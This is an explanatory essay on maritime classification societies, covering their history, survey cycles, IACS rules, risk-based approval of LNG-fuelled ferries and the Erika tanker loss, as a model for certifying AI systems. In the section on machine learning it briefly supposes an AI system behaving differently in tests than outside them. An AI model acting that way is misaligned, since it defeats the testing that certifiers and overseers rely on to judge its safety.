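# Maritime classification as a model for third-party certification of AI systems

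## How ship classification works

Classification societies are private bodies that write technical rules for ships, certify ships against those rules and inspect them for as long as they stay in class. The Norwegian society DNV and several competitors now also sell assurance and certification for artificial intelligence. Lawmakers and researchers, meanwhile, are drafting auditing regimes for high-risk AI systems and for the most capable models. Whether the shipping model would work for AI depends on who writes the rules, what is certified, how often anyone checks it, who pays, who can stop a system from operating, who checks the certifier, and who is liable for the certifier's mistakes.

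### Origins

Ship classification began as a service to insurers. In the second half of the eighteenth century, London's marine underwriters, who took on part of the risk of a voyage in return for a premium, did business at Edward Lloyd's coffee house. They needed to know the condition of the ships that owners asked them to insure. In 1760, customers of the coffee house formed a society to collect this information. The society's earliest surviving Register Book covers 1764 to 1766.

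Early ship classification graded hull and equipment separately, according to *Classification societies* (2022) by the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), which seven leading societies formed in 1968. Each hull received an A, E, I, O or U for how well it was built and how sound it remained. Equipment received a G, M or B, for good, middling or bad. Numbers later replaced the equipment letters, and the top grade became "A1", which Royal Museums Greenwich's *Lloyd's Register Of Shipping* traces to about 1775.

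Subscriptions to the Register Book paid for the surveyors, according to Lloyd's Register, the modern successor of the 1760 society. The people who relied on the grades therefore paid for them. In an Oxford case study, Harris (2019) identifies marine insurers as the book's main users, though merchants and investors also consulted it. Many Lloyd's underwriters sat on the society's committee.

Shipowners had less say in the register. In 1797 a new grading method favoured ships built in London, and owners elsewhere objected and started a rival register in 1799. The University of Glasgow's *Lloyd's Register of Shipping* identifies one register, the "Red Book", with a society made up mainly of shipowners and the other, the "Green Book", with one made up mainly of underwriters. A single reconstituted society ended the split in 1834. That year it published rules for construction and survey, so owners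 could read the requirements in advance. It also began to employ its own surveyors, work that retired sea captains had done earlier, and a memorandum of that year called for "men of talent, integrity, and firmness".

Classification societies spread during the nineteenth century. Bureau Veritas opened in Antwerp in 1828, followed by the Italian society RINA in 1861 and the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) in 1862. In Norway, mutual clubs insured ships, and shipping was expanding beyond local areas. The clubs together founded Det Norske Veritas (DNV) in 1864 because they wanted one set of rules for judging the risk of insuring a ship, according to DNV's *Our history*. In 1867, about 600 shipowners, shipbuilders and insurers founded Germanischer Lloyd in Hamburg, and the society merged with DNV in 2013.

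The early system's grades have mostly disappeared, and a ship today is either "in class" or out of it. The societies' customers have also changed. Smeele and Stevens's *Classification societies and the public interest* lists shipowners and shipbuilders alongside insurers as the parties who now instruct and pay the societies. The dangers of this arrangement became a public issue after the tanker *Erika* sank in 1999.

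### One ship through the system

The owner of a new bulk carrier, a ship for loose cargo such as grain or iron ore, first needs a classification society. The flag state, the country where the owner registers the ship, accepts statutory work only from societies it has authorised. The Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore (2025), for example, lists eight.

The society's engineers then review the design plans against the class rules, a step known as plan approval. They look at the strength of the hull and at the reliability of propulsion, steering, power generation and other essential systems. IACS is firm that the rules are not a design code. The naval architect designs the ship and the society checks the result. (If the design has features that the rules do not cover, such as an unfamiliar fuel, the society uses a separate risk-based procedure.)

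While the yard builds the ship, the society's surveyors check on site that the work follows the approved plans. They also visit the factories that make the steel, engine, generators and castings, and attend the sea trials. The society considers the request for a certificate only after these checks. The certificate carries notations, which are short codes for the type of ship, any limits on where it may operate, and any voluntary standards it meets beyond the minimum. The society also enters the ship in its published register.

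The certificate lasts five years. If it expires on 15 April, each 15 April during its term is an "anniversary date", and the other surveys are scheduled around those dates.

| Survey | When | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Annual | Within three months either side of each anniversary | General inspection of hull, equipment and machinery, with some tests; several hours to a few days |
| Intermediate | From three months before the second anniversary to three months after the third | Closer checks on the structure; thickness measurements and dry-docking for some ships, depending on type and age |
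| Renewal, or "special" | Every five years; work may start at the fourth annual survey | Extensive examination of structure, machinery and systems, with thickness measurements; sometimes several weeks |
| Bottom | Twice in five years, at most 36 months apart | Examination of the outside of the hull, in dry dock or afloat |
| Boiler | Twice in five years | Internal and external examination |

Surveys become more demanding as a ship ages, but a surveyor may board only once in twelve months, and IACS acknowledges that it is "neither possible nor expected" for the surveyor to examine the entire structure. Surveyors therefore sample the structure, checking the places where experience and the ship's age suggest corrosion, high stress or fatigue.

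Between surveys, the society depends on the owner, who must maintain the ship and promptly report any damage that might affect class. A ship can lose class solely because its owner carried out major repairs or alterations without calling a surveyor. But the society has to find out first, and its main source of information is the owner, who has the most reason to conceal the work. IACS acknowledges that classification works only if the builder and owner cooperate openly.

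### Corrosion, deadlines and loss of class

At the intermediate survey, an ultrasonic gauge may show that steel plating in a ballast tank has thinned. The rules allow some thinning, or "wastage". If the loss exceeds the limit and affects the ship's strength or watertightness, or soon will, the owner must repair it promptly and thoroughly. If the surveyor judges that the damage, or a temporary repair, is acceptable for a limited time, the society issues a condition of class, which is a repair or other action that the owner must complete by a set date to keep the certificate. For a slight dent that does not affect overall strength, the society only puts a note on file, called a memorandum.

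IACS's *Procedure for Suspension and Reinstatement or Withdrawal of Class* (2019), revised again with effect from January 2026, sets out what its member societies do when an owner misses a deadline. An owner who lets a condition run past its due date faces a suspension procedure, unless the society has agreed to a postponement. The rule for missed surveys is harsher, because suspension is automatic. Class is suspended on the day the five-year certificate expires if the renewal survey is incomplete, and three months after the due date if an annual survey is incomplete, unless a surveyor is already attending to complete the survey.

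The society may extend the renewal deadline by up to three months if no dry dock or repair yard is available, or if essential spare parts are missing. It may do so only after a surveyor has boarded the ship, carried out an annual survey, re-examined any open conditions, completed as much of the renewal survey as practicable and recommended the extension. When an owner completes an overdue survey, the society credits it from the original due date, so the owner gains no extra time by being late.

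If a ship's class has been suspended for six months because of overdue surveys or conditions, the society withdraws it. The suspension can last longer only if the ship is not trading. When it suspends or withdraws class, the society writes to the owner and the flag state, publishes the news on its website, and passes it to databases such as Equasis. It also informs the ship's insurers if they ask.

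It is less certain how quickly this happens in practice. IACS acknowledges that societies record survey dates but do not systematically monitor them, so a ship can meet the conditions for suspension for some time before anyone decides whether to suspend it. Until then, the society generally cannot confirm that the ship is in class.

An owner facing an expensive repair might prefer to find a more lenient society. Under the transfer procedure of IACS (2022), the new society may accept the ship only after the owner has dealt with any surveys and conditions that were overdue at the old one. Similarly, if a ship is classed by two societies and one suspends its class for technical reasons, that society must inform the other within five working days. The other must then suspend class too, unless it can document that the suspension is wrong. These rules bind only societies that submit to IACS's quality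 scheme, so an owner can still move to a society outside it.

### Who writes the rules

Each society publishes its own class rules. Its engineers draft them using research, experience with ships in service, and advice from industry and academia, which often comes through standing technical committees. In its *Annual Review 2024* (2025), IACS calls the process the "class cycle". Research leads to rules, engineers apply the rules to plans, surveyors see how the resulting ships fare in the yard and at sea, and their findings inform the next revision of the rules.

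In May 2024, IACS adopted two requirements in response to the loss of containers overboard. One covers the software that crews use to plan container lashing, and the other covers the approval of securing gear. Both apply to ships whose owners sign a building contract on or after 1 July 2025. Design rules are commonly introduced this way, which leaves the existing fleet largely unaffected and phases in the new standard as new ships are built.

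IACS has twelve members: ABS, Bureau Veritas, China Classification Society, ClassNK of Japan, Croatian Register of Shipping, DNV, Indian Register of Shipping, Korean Register, Lloyd's Register, Polish Register of Shipping, RINA and Türk Loydu. The Russian register lost its membership in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. At the end of 2024 the members classed about 1,391 million of the world fleet's 1,485 million gross tons (a measure of a ship's enclosed volume), or roughly 94 per cent. Their share of the number of ships was lower, at 57,283 out of 73,148. The ships outside IACS are mostly small, averaging around 6,000 gross tons against 24,000 for those inside. ABS's *Annual Review 2025* reports a fleet of 312 million gross tons at the end of 2025, the largest of any society.

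These competitors must each write the minimum technical standards adopted by IACS, called "unified requirements", into their own rules. A member may exceed the minimum, and may enter a reservation if it gives technical reasons. Members cannot enter reservations to the Common Structural Rules, which govern the hulls of bulk carriers and oil tankers, so none of the twelve could win the contract for the bulk carrier described above by offering to approve a weaker hull. Other IACS documents set out how members should interpret vague passages in international conventions when the flag state has given no instructions, and how they should carry out procedures such as suspension.

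IACS accepts that governments, rather than the societies, decide how safe a ship should be, acting through the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. For the hulls of tankers and bulk carriers, the IMO sets goals, the societies write the detailed criteria, and IMO auditors verify that the criteria meet the goals. In 2024, IACS deferred to the IMO on releases of ammonia from ships that burn it as fuel. It adopted a requirement in January but withdrew it in November, before it took effect, because the text differed from guidelines that the IMO was still drafting and IACS feared this would confuse the industry.

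IACS produces a steady number of resolutions and recommendations each year, but large changes are slow. It counted 85 new or revised ones in 2024, and its work that year took almost 100 person-years in total. Marine Link's *IACS 2025 Annual Review Highlights Safety Role of Class* (2026) gives 78 for 2025. The Common Structural Rules date from December 2005 and took effect in April 2006. IACS is now revising them, in part because it has better data on the waves that ships meet. Shipping companies and builders raised concerns about the new wave loads, and after two workshops in 2024 IACS moved publication of the changes to July 2027 and expected them to enter into force in July 2029.

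IACS reports a "dramatic improvement in casualty statistics" since the Common Structural Rules came in. It attributes this to the rules together with a stricter survey programme and new standards for the coatings of ballast tanks and cargo holds. That is plausible, but IACS is assessing its own rules, and the effect of the hull rules cannot be separated from that of the other measures using these statistics.

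### Two kinds of certificate

A class certificate is a private document in which a classification society confirms that a ship meets the society's own rules. A cargo ship in international trade also needs statutory certificates, which the law requires and the flag state is responsible for. These cover matters including how deeply the owner may load the ship, the safety of its construction and equipment, and pollution prevention.

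Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a flag state must exercise effective control over its ships and take the measures necessary for safety at sea. Many flag states lack the experts, staff or worldwide offices to inspect ships themselves, and Smeele and Stevens add that some lack the desire. International conventions therefore allow a flag state to authorise a classification society, then called a recognised organisation, to inspect ships and issue statutory (legally required) certificates on its behalf. Each state decides how much to delegate. In most cases the society may order repairs, and may withdraw the statutory certificate if the owner does not carry them out.

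One surveyor often does a ship's class and statutory surveys on the same visit. The two run on similar five-year cycles, and societies try to schedule them together. When a class survey also serves as evidence that the ship meets a legal requirement, it counts as a survey for the flag state too. IACS members generally refuse statutory work on ships they do not class.

Class and statutory requirements still differ in their legal basis and in the powers a society has over them. IACS (2019) distinguishes a condition of class from a "statutory condition", which an owner must meet to keep a certificate required by law. A society can waive or postpone a condition of class on its own authority, but it needs the flag state's permission to do the same for a statutory condition. Some states give this permission in advance, within limits. Singapore, for example, lets its eight societies issue short-term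 certificates of up to two months while an owner repairs or replaces certain broken equipment.

The two systems also depend on each other. The main safety treaty, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), requires ships to meet the structural, mechanical and electrical rules of a recognised society, or national standards that are equally safe. This has made private rules part of public law. When a society suspends a ship's class, certain statutory certificates also become invalid, which is why the letter to the flag state has to mention them.

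### Why owners need class

Smeele and Stevens call it "entirely impossible" to operate a vessel commercially without a class certificate. A classification society's only real sanction is to withdraw that certificate, since it cannot arrest a ship or fine its owner. This works because so many others refuse to deal with a ship that lacks one.

Because of the SOLAS requirement, a flag state ordinarily expects a ship in international trade to be classed before registering it. Without valid statutory certificates, the ship cannot lawfully make international voyages. Under port state control, a country can also inspect foreign ships that enter its ports and detain those that don't meet the required standards. Some ports ask for a class certificate before they let a ship in.

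Insurers still rely on class, as they did in 1760, but not unconditionally. West P&I, a mutual club that insures shipowners against liability, requires its own inspection of tankers aged ten years or more that have recently carried heavy fuel oil as cargo, according to its *Condition surveys*. It waives this requirement if the ship has passed a class renewal survey within the previous six months, or if an IACS society has given it one of the top two ratings in a separate condition assessment. A survey for the club itself counts for twelve months, twice as long as a class renewal survey.

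Charterers, the companies that hire ships, employ vetting inspectors who read the class records along with other inspection reports, so a condition of class can harm the owner commercially well before its deadline. In *The Respective Roles of Classification Societies and Vetting Agencies*, IACS describes conditions as an aid to planning maintenance on a ship that is still safe to operate, and complains that vetting agencies use them to flag matters unrelated to safety. A condition can also harm an owner who wants to sell. Most buyers of second-hand ships, according to i-law's *Ship Sale and Purchase*, rely on the class records and on a certificate at delivery that the ship is in class and free of conditions.

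### What a class certificate leaves out

Many people rely on the certificate, but it covers only the ship's compliance with the society's rules at the time of the survey. IACS warns that nobody should read it as "a warranty of safety, fitness for purpose or seaworthiness". The society has no control over how the owner crews, operates and maintains the ship between surveys.

Classification does not normally cover the number and qualifications of the crew, the ship's manoeuvring performance, spare parts or life-saving appliances. Statutory certificates deal with some of these, but a ship with an exhausted crew can still be fully in class.

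The societies are sometimes less careful when they address the public. IACS's *Classification Societies in a Nutshell*, a two-page introduction, credits them with the experience to "guarantee that ships sailing on our oceans today are safe". The longer paper denies that they are guarantors of safety. A society's lawyers would defend the longer paper's position, and how far that position protects a society when a certified ship breaks up was an issue in the litigation over the tanker *Prestige*.

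### Assurance, audit, certification and related terms

The vocabulary of checking is loose in everyday use, and the same words recur in AI policy with real legal consequences.

Assurance is the broadest term and means any work that gives others justified confidence in a claim about a system or organisation. A charterer's vetting department provides assurance when it studies a tanker's records and decides that the ship is fit for a particular cargo, even if no certificate is issued.

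An audit is an independent examination of a system or organisation against its own claims or a stated standard. Shipping companies, for instance, must have a system for managing safety, and auditors visit to check whether staff follow it. IACS (2018) defines this kind of audit as "systematic and independent verification" through objective evidence. An audit may produce only a list of findings.

In certification, a third party goes a step further and formally states that a product, system or organisation meets stated requirements. A class certificate, for example, covers one particular ship, while management-system certification covers how an organisation runs its processes. IACS's *Members Certificates* records that every IACS member is certified under ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management. This certification is evidence that a society has orderly procedures for its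 surveys, but a cargo owner cannot use it to judge the condition of any given hull.

Conformity assessment is the process of showing that a product meets legal or technical requirements. Depending on the rules, the manufacturer may do this alone or may need a third party. For example, since January 2026 an IACS requirement has set out how a company that makes synthetic material for ships' propeller shaft bearings must describe the product, select samples and test them for strength and wear. If the results are satisfactory, a classification society issues a type approval certificate.

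The laboratory that runs those tests must be accredited to ISO/IEC 17025. Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifier, auditor or laboratory is competent to do its work, so here it covers the laboratory's competence, not the quality of the bearing. A flag state makes a similar judgement when it authorises a classification society, but it also delegates some of its own powers to the society, which accreditation alone does not do.

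## Gas-fuelled ships: approving a design that the rules do not cover

Class rules grow out of experience with ships in service, so they are little help to an owner who wants a design that no society has classed before. Under risk-based approval, the designer produces evidence that the new design's risk is acceptable, or no greater than that of a conventional ship. Ships fuelled by liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is natural gas cooled until it becomes a liquid, were first approved one at a time in this way, and a binding international code now covers them.

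### The first LNG ferry

In the 1990s, the only international safety standard for gas as a ship's fuel covered LNG carriers, which had burned the vapour that boils off their cargo since 1964, and it did not suit other ships. *The Norwegian LNG Ferry* (Einang and Haavik, 2000) describes how Norway managed without a suitable standard for *Glutra*, a ferry for 100 cars and 300 passengers.

A few small vessels already ran on compressed gas. The Canadian ferry *Klatawa*, converted in 1985, had its gas cylinders, pipes and engines on the main deck. Its main safety feature was that no gas went below that deck. *Glutra*'s designers put two LNG tanks under the main deck, so they needed a different safety argument.

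The Norwegian Maritime Directorate, which regulated the safety of ships and passengers, would not allow gas if an accident, even an improbable one, could have unacceptable consequences for passengers. After studies showed that designers could limit the consequences of any possible accident, the Directorate agreed to develop regulations. The task force that wrote them included the Directorate, the public roads and fire authorities, two ferry operators and two technical advisers. DNV was not a member, but the task force consulted it on particular subjects.

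The regulations required double piping for all gas inside the ship, at least two engine rooms, and separate fuel supplies. The ferry still had to be able to reach port after a fire or explosion. Gas detectors had to raise an alarm at 20 per cent of the lower explosive limit, the lowest concentration of gas in air that can ignite. If two out of three detectors measured 60 per cent of that limit, the system had to shut off the gas automatically.

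*Glutra*'s builders put each of its four generator sets in a separate engine room above the main deck. An explosion analysis found that, in the worst case, the engine-room door would burst and release the pressure without affecting the other rooms. Two of the four sets were enough for normal operation.

The ferry entered service in February 2000, and the task force finished the regulations that August, after revising them to reflect the ferry's first months. The Norwegian Directorate of Public Roads financed the ship, which cost 30 per cent more than a similar diesel ferry. Einang and Haavik report more than half a year of uninterrupted service, but both their employers sat on the task force, so the two were partly judging their own work. Half a year is also far too short to show how often something as rare as an explosion would happen.

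### From one ferry to a binding code

DNV issued certification notes for gas-burning engines in 1994 and had drafted a rule proposal by the time the ferry *Glutra* entered service. It published its first rules for gas-fuelled ships in 2001, about a year later. In April 2003, *Viking Energy* became the first offshore supply ship to use LNG, according to Equinor's *LNG-fuelled supply ships* (2003). Norway proposed an international code the following year.

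| Date | Step | Who had to comply |
|---|---|---|
| February 2000 | *Glutra* enters service | – |
| August 2000 | Norway completes its regulations | Gas-fuelled passenger ships under Norwegian regulation |
| 2001 | DNV publishes its first rules | Gas-fuelled ships seeking DNV class |
| June 2009 | IMO adopts interim guidelines | Nobody, unless a government chose to apply them |
| June 2015 | IMO adopts the IGF Code | Nobody yet |
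| 1 January 2017 | The IGF Code enters into force | New ships under SOLAS that use gas or other low-flashpoint fuels |

The IGF Code (International Code of Safety for Ships using Gases or other Low-flashpoint Fuels) took effect almost 17 years after *Glutra* entered service. Low-flashpoint fuels give off ignitable vapour at relatively low temperatures. IMO describes the code as goal-based, meaning that each section states a goal and the functions a design must perform to meet it. The accompanying amendments to SOLAS added a method for approving alternative designs.

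DNV GL, as the society called itself after merging with Germanischer Lloyd, says the interim guidelines were based on its own rules. It also says that both societies worked on the guidelines and the later code for the Norwegian and German governments. Its timeline places the guidelines in 2010, when they came into force, although they were adopted in 2009.

A company has an obvious reason to claim the credit in its own brochure, and some of the substance appears in the regulations for *Glutra*. IMO's *Interim guidelines on safety for natural gas-fuelled engine installations in ships* (2009) state that an explosion should not damage any space other than the one where it occurs. They also call for a risk analysis of any new or altered concept, and urge governments and industry to submit their practical experience. The requirements therefore passed from a national regulator to a private society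 and then to IMO, with operating experience informing them along the way.

The private society moved much faster than IMO, but its rules reached far fewer ships. IMO's delay mattered less because LNG spread slowly. The first LNG-fuelled ships outside Norwegian waters entered service only in 2013, according to maritimes.gr's *LNG as fuel is spreading into worldwide shipping*. The lack of a binding code may have discouraged owners elsewhere.

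Newer fuels now follow the same approval route. The Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Approval of alternative design and arrangements for ships using alternative fuels* (2024) requires risk-based approval for ammonia, hydrogen and methanol projects because the rules for these fuels are not ready. IMO approved interim guidelines for ammonia in December 2024.

For autonomous ships, IMO has planned the stages in advance. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* reports that IMO adopted a voluntary code in May 2026. The road map in IMO's *Maritime Safety Committee* (2024) then provides for a period for gathering experience, a mandatory code by July 2030, and entry into force in January 2032.

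### How risk-based approval works

IMO's *Guidelines for the approval of alternatives and equivalents* (2013) acknowledge that prescriptive rules can hold back innovation. They set out a process for flag states to approve designs that depart from the rules. The applicant normally does the analysis and pays for it, while the flag state decides. According to the Danish Maritime Authority's *Approval process of alternative design and arrangements*, the process in Denmark starts with an enquiry to the authority's "Future Lab".

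DNV has a similar procedure, called technology qualification, for products that existing standards do not fully cover. DNV's *Technology qualification* reports that more than 120 technologies have gone through it, from safety valves for oil wells to tidal energy systems. The two procedures involve much the same engineering but differ in legal effect, because qualification is a private service and only the flag state can accept an alternative to a treaty requirement.

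The designer first defines what the new system must do and under what conditions. On a gas-fuelled ferry, for example, the fuel system must deliver gas to the engines, contain leaks, and leave enough power to reach port after a failure. The designer then separates the new parts from the familiar ones, a step that DNV's *Technology qualification for energy* calls technology assessment. The ferry's hull can go through ordinary plan approval, so the special analysis can focus on the tanks, pipes and engine rooms.

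Next, a group of designers, operators and safety specialists looks for hazards. They go through the system asking what could fail, what would cause the failure and what would happen next. To rank the results, they can use the scales in Germany and IACS's *Revisions to the FSA Guidelines* (2024):

Frequency index = 6 + log₁₀(accidents per ship-year)

Severity index = 3 + log₁₀(equivalent deaths per accident)

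A ship-year is one ship operating for one year. An accident that happens once a year in a fleet of 1,000 ships has a frequency index of 3, and an accident that kills one person has a severity index of 3. The scales are logarithmic, so adding the two indices ranks hazards in the same order as multiplying frequency by severity. Germany and IACS also proposed warning analysts not to discard a catastrophe just because it is extremely rare and has no historical record.

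Analysts then estimate the frequency and consequences of the serious hazards in more detail. They use accident records, component failure rates, physical calculations and, where data are missing, expert judgement. Germany and IACS wanted analysts to document the assumptions behind that judgement and to consider whether recent changes in design or operation had made old accident data misleading.

A designer must judge the results against a benchmark, which can be a conventional ship that does the same job or a numerical limit. For *Glutra*, the Maritime Directorate instead set a limit on the consequences alone, because it had almost no comparable ships from which to estimate frequencies.

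The designer adds safeguards where the analysis shows that the design falls short, then repeats the calculation. Tests then check the assumptions, such as whether a valve closes in time or a tank withstands its design pressure. If the evidence is good enough, the flag state approves the design with conditions. A regulator could require, for instance, that the ship take on fuel only at night, when it is docked without passengers, as *Glutra* did.

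The approval holds only for the design and conditions that the applicant analysed. SOLAS requires the analysis to be redone if there is a change in the assumptions or operating restrictions behind an alternative design. DNV's *Technology Qualification* likewise provides for requalification when a technology is modified or will face new operating conditions. SOLAS also requires flag states to send information about the alternatives they approve to IMO, which circulates it to other governments. This is one way a single approval can contribute to general rules.

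### Putting numbers on acceptable risk

The best-known numerical criteria in shipping come from IMO's guidelines for Formal Safety Assessment (FSA), a method of evaluating proposed regulations. IMO's *Formal Safety Assessment* traces the method partly to the 1988 explosion on the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha, which killed 167 people. The United Kingdom took the idea to IMO in 1993, and IMO approved the first guidelines in 2002, according to IACS's *Proposals for increasing the visibility of Formal Safety Assessment at IMO* (2026). IMO designed FSA for making rules, but analysts can also use its criteria to assess a single design.

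The guidelines set the highest tolerable risk of death at 1 in 1,000 per year for a crew member and 1 in 10,000 for a passenger or a member of the public ashore. They suggest limits ten times stricter for new ships, and treat a risk below 1 in a million per year as negligible. These figures cover all the accidents a person faces on board, so the risk from any one hazard has to be lower than the limit.

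Between the tolerable limit and the negligible level, the designer should make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", usually shortened to ALARP. A safeguard is worth adding unless its cost is out of proportion to the risk it removes. The usual test is the gross cost of averting a fatality:

Gross cost of averting a fatality = lifetime cost of the safeguard ÷ expected number of deaths it prevents

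The older guidelines gave an illustrative threshold of US$3 million. Germany and IACS supported Norway's proposal to raise it and suggested US$8.7 million, calculated from 2019 data. IMO has since approved revised guidelines, but its published summary of them does not mention the threshold.

A second version of the test subtracts economic benefits, such as avoided damage to the ship, from the cost of the safeguard. Germany and IACS recommended starting with the gross cost, before these benefits are subtracted. They warned that an analyst could make a preferred safeguard look better by crediting it with more economic benefits than the alternatives.

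### A worked example

This example is invented, including all its figures. A designer proposes a new gas-fuelled ferry and wants to know the risk from an explosion in the engine room.

Gas leaks into the engine room once in 100 ship-years, and one leak in 20 explodes. The frequency of explosions is therefore:

0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 per ship-year, or once in 2,000 ship-years

An explosion kills two crew members on average, so the expected loss of life is:

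0.0005 × 2 = 0.001 deaths per ship-year

Engine-room fires on a comparable diesel ferry cause 0.0012 deaths per ship-year. The gas ferry's risk from this hazard is slightly lower. If 20 crew members share the gas ferry's risk equally, each faces a risk of 0.00005 per year, or 1 in 20,000. That is below the limit for crew, but the other hazards on board still have to be added.

The designer now considers an extra shut-off system that would halve the number of explosions. It would cost $75,000 over the ferry's 30-year life and prevent:

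0.0005 deaths per year × 30 years = 0.015 deaths

The gross cost of averting a fatality is $75,000 ÷ 0.015, or $5 million. The system fails the test at a threshold of $3 million and passes at $8.7 million.

The result also depends heavily on the estimate that one leak in 20 explodes. If the true figure is one in ten, the ferry is more dangerous than the diesel one and the safeguard costs $2.5 million per death averted. If it is one in 50, the cost rises to $12.5 million, which exceeds both thresholds. A careful analyst would report this range, because $5 million alone looks more certain than it is.

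### Would the method work for machine learning?

Risk-based approval worked for LNG-fuelled ships because engineers understood how gas systems fail, had some accident history to draw on, could compare the new ship with a diesel one, and had time to learn before the design changed. Machine-learning systems, which developers train on data instead of programming rule by rule, meet these conditions only in part.

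The physics of a gas leak is well understood. Methane ignites only when it makes up at least about 5 per cent of the air, so *Glutra*'s alarm threshold corresponds to roughly 1 per cent and its shutdown threshold to 3 per cent. Engineers can also calculate the pressure of an explosion and design a door to release it. A large machine-learning model's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical parameters, and developers cannot reliably work out from them which inputs will cause a dangerous mistake. They therefore have no equivalent of methane's explosive limit from which to set a safety margin.

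Redundancy is also harder to achieve with AI models. Two-out-of-three voting works if the detectors tend to fail for different reasons, but three copies of the same model will probably all make the same mistake when given the same misleading input.

Statistics are more useful for measuring an AI system's common errors than its rare disasters. A popular system may handle more requests in a day than a fleet of ships makes voyages in decades, so its developer can measure common errors very well. But if a system gets through *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. To show that it fails less than once in a million uses, a tester would therefore need about three million failure-free trials. Those trials would also have to resemble real use, which is especially hard to achieve because some people deliberately try to misuse the system.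 The system would also have to behave the same way in tests as it does outside them.

Some AI systems have a conventional counterpart. A hospital can compare software that reads X-rays with radiologists looking at the same images, and a regulator can compare the crash rates of self-driving cars and human drivers. A general-purpose model has no single counterpart, since the same model may write software, answer medical questions and operate a computer. Its developer could show that it is no worse than the previous version, but that version's risk may never have been acceptable.

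Ships and AI systems differ most in how often they are replaced. A ship often serves for 25 years or more, and its basic design changes little in that time. AI developers may replace a model within months, and may change its instructions or give it new tools in between. Each change can invalidate earlier tests, much as DNV requires requalification for a new operating condition. A 17-year route to a binding code would outlast many generations of models. DNV's first rules are a more useful precedent. They came about a year after *Glutra*, but only because DNV had already spent several years on the subject.

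A structured argument can make up for some of the missing statistics. Lloyd's Register's *Guidance Notes for Technology Qualification* define qualification as providing "evidence and arguments to support claims" that a technology will work reliably within specific limits. The developer states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and supplies evidence for each one. A reviewer can then challenge one step in the argument without judging the whole system at once.

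For example, nobody had enough data to calculate how often *Glutra*'s engine rooms would explode, but the designers could argue that an explosion would burst the door, the pressure would escape, the other engine rooms would survive, and the remaining engines would bring the ferry to port. Engineers could check each claim separately.

The same approach suits AI when the argument rests on the system around the model. Suppose a hospital uses a model to draft prescriptions but doesn't let it send them to the pharmacy. Inspectors can check that restriction without predicting everything the model might write. They would still need evidence that doctors notice the model's mistakes instead of approving drafts automatically. A trial with deliberately inserted errors could provide some of that evidence.

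The argument is weaker when it depends on how the model will behave. For example, a claim that a model will never help someone build a weapon rests largely on tests of its answers, which can miss rare failures. A structured argument makes this weakness visible, but the reviewer still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough.

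## The Erika: inspectors paid by the owners they inspect

A reviewer has to be willing to reject weak evidence, but a shipowner chooses and pays the classification society that reviews its ship, and can switch to a competitor. The loss of the tanker *Erika* off Brittany in December 1999 made this arrangement a political issue, and the European Union responded by supervising the societies much more closely.

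### A ship with four societies

The *Erika* was 24 years old when it sank. In its *Report of the Enquiry into the Sinking of the Erika*, France's Permanent Commission of Enquiry into Accidents at Sea (CPEM) counted three flags, eight names, four managers and four classification societies, all members of IACS, over the ship's life. Two Liberian companies controlled the Maltese company that owned the ship, and the investigators could not establish with certainty who was behind them.

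The ship mainly carried heavy fuel oil and other very polluting cargoes like it. The CPEM concluded that freight rates for this trade covered an owner's costs only if the owner made drastic savings, especially on maintenance. Earlier owners had also made the hull more vulnerable by converting the No. 2 wing tanks, one on each side of the ship, from cargo tanks into ballast tanks, which hold seawater to keep a lightly loaded ship stable. Heavy oil protects bare steel, but seawater corrodes it, and almost none of the protective coating remained. Condensation caused by heated cargo in the adjacent tanks made the corrosion worse.

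| Date | Society and place | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 1997 | Bureau Veritas, Ravenna | No. 2 tanks unacceptable; steel up to 19 per cent thinner; several frames need replacing |
| February 1998 | RINA, Aliaga (survey before accepting the ship) | Deck plating 18 to 68 per cent thinner, with holes; cracked frames; ship unacceptable without major repairs |
| June to August 1998 | RINA, Bijela (renewal survey) | Yard replaces about 100 tonnes of steel; RINA gives the ship its highest class |
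| August 1999 | RINA, Genoa (annual survey, first part) | Covers only the engine and the system that keeps tanks free of explosive gas |
| 22–24 November 1999 | RINA, Augusta (annual survey, second part) | Poor coating and thinned deck stiffeners; new measurements due by January 2000 |

The owner left Bureau Veritas just before the ship's five-year renewal survey. That looks like an attempt to find a more lenient classification society, but RINA's first surveyor was strict, and the manager dropped a plan to class the ship with RINA that March. During the summer repairs, the yard replaced half of the deck's lengthwise stiffeners and the upper parts of nearly all the frames in the No. 2 tanks.

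The CPEM criticised how the parties carried out this work. An owner and a society should start planning a renewal survey almost a year ahead, but here they had no time for that. RINA's surveyor was not present throughout the repairs. Some of the new deck plates were 12 millimetres thick where the originals had been 16. A contractor measured the steel at about 7,000 points, which the CPEM considered too few for a ship of that size.

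The second part of the annual survey took place a week after the permitted period ended. The surveyor saw a corroded ladder and worn stiffeners but did not measure the steel. The CPEM thought he could only have given the starboard No. 2 tank a "cursory inspection". It also found his request for new measurements worrying, because surveyors do not normally ask for them after a routine annual survey. The certificates stayed valid until 31 January 2000, and the ship broke in two eighteen days after the survey ended.

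### How the hull failed

The *Erika* left Dunkirk on 8 December with 30,884 tonnes of heavy fuel oil and met a storm in the Bay of Biscay. At 12.40 on 11 December, the crew noticed that the ship was leaning to starboard.

According to the CPEM's reconstruction, a crack was letting oil through the wall between a full cargo tank and the starboard No. 2 tank. This wall also supported the frames across the tank. As the frames buckled, the side plating lost its support, cracked and let in the sea. The crew found three cracks in the deck, the longest about 2.4 metres. The master headed for shelter at Donges, but the damage spread overnight and a panel of side plating tore away. About two hours later, soon after eight in the morning, the bottom gave way and the ship broke in two. Helicopters rescued all 26 people, but the oil polluted several hundred kilometres of coast.

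Using thickness measurements from 1998, the investigators calculated that the deck's resistance to bending exceeded the IACS minimum by 5.5 per cent amidships and by 3.4 per cent at the No. 2 tanks. Those figures assume that every part of the structure is still properly attached. Without the wall between the tanks, resistance fell to 13 per cent below the minimum. A deck panel that should buckle at a stress of 155 megapascals would buckle at only 43 if one stiffener came loose. The CPEM considered deep corrosion in spots of a few square centimetres far more dangerous than the general thinning, and average measurements can easily miss such spots.

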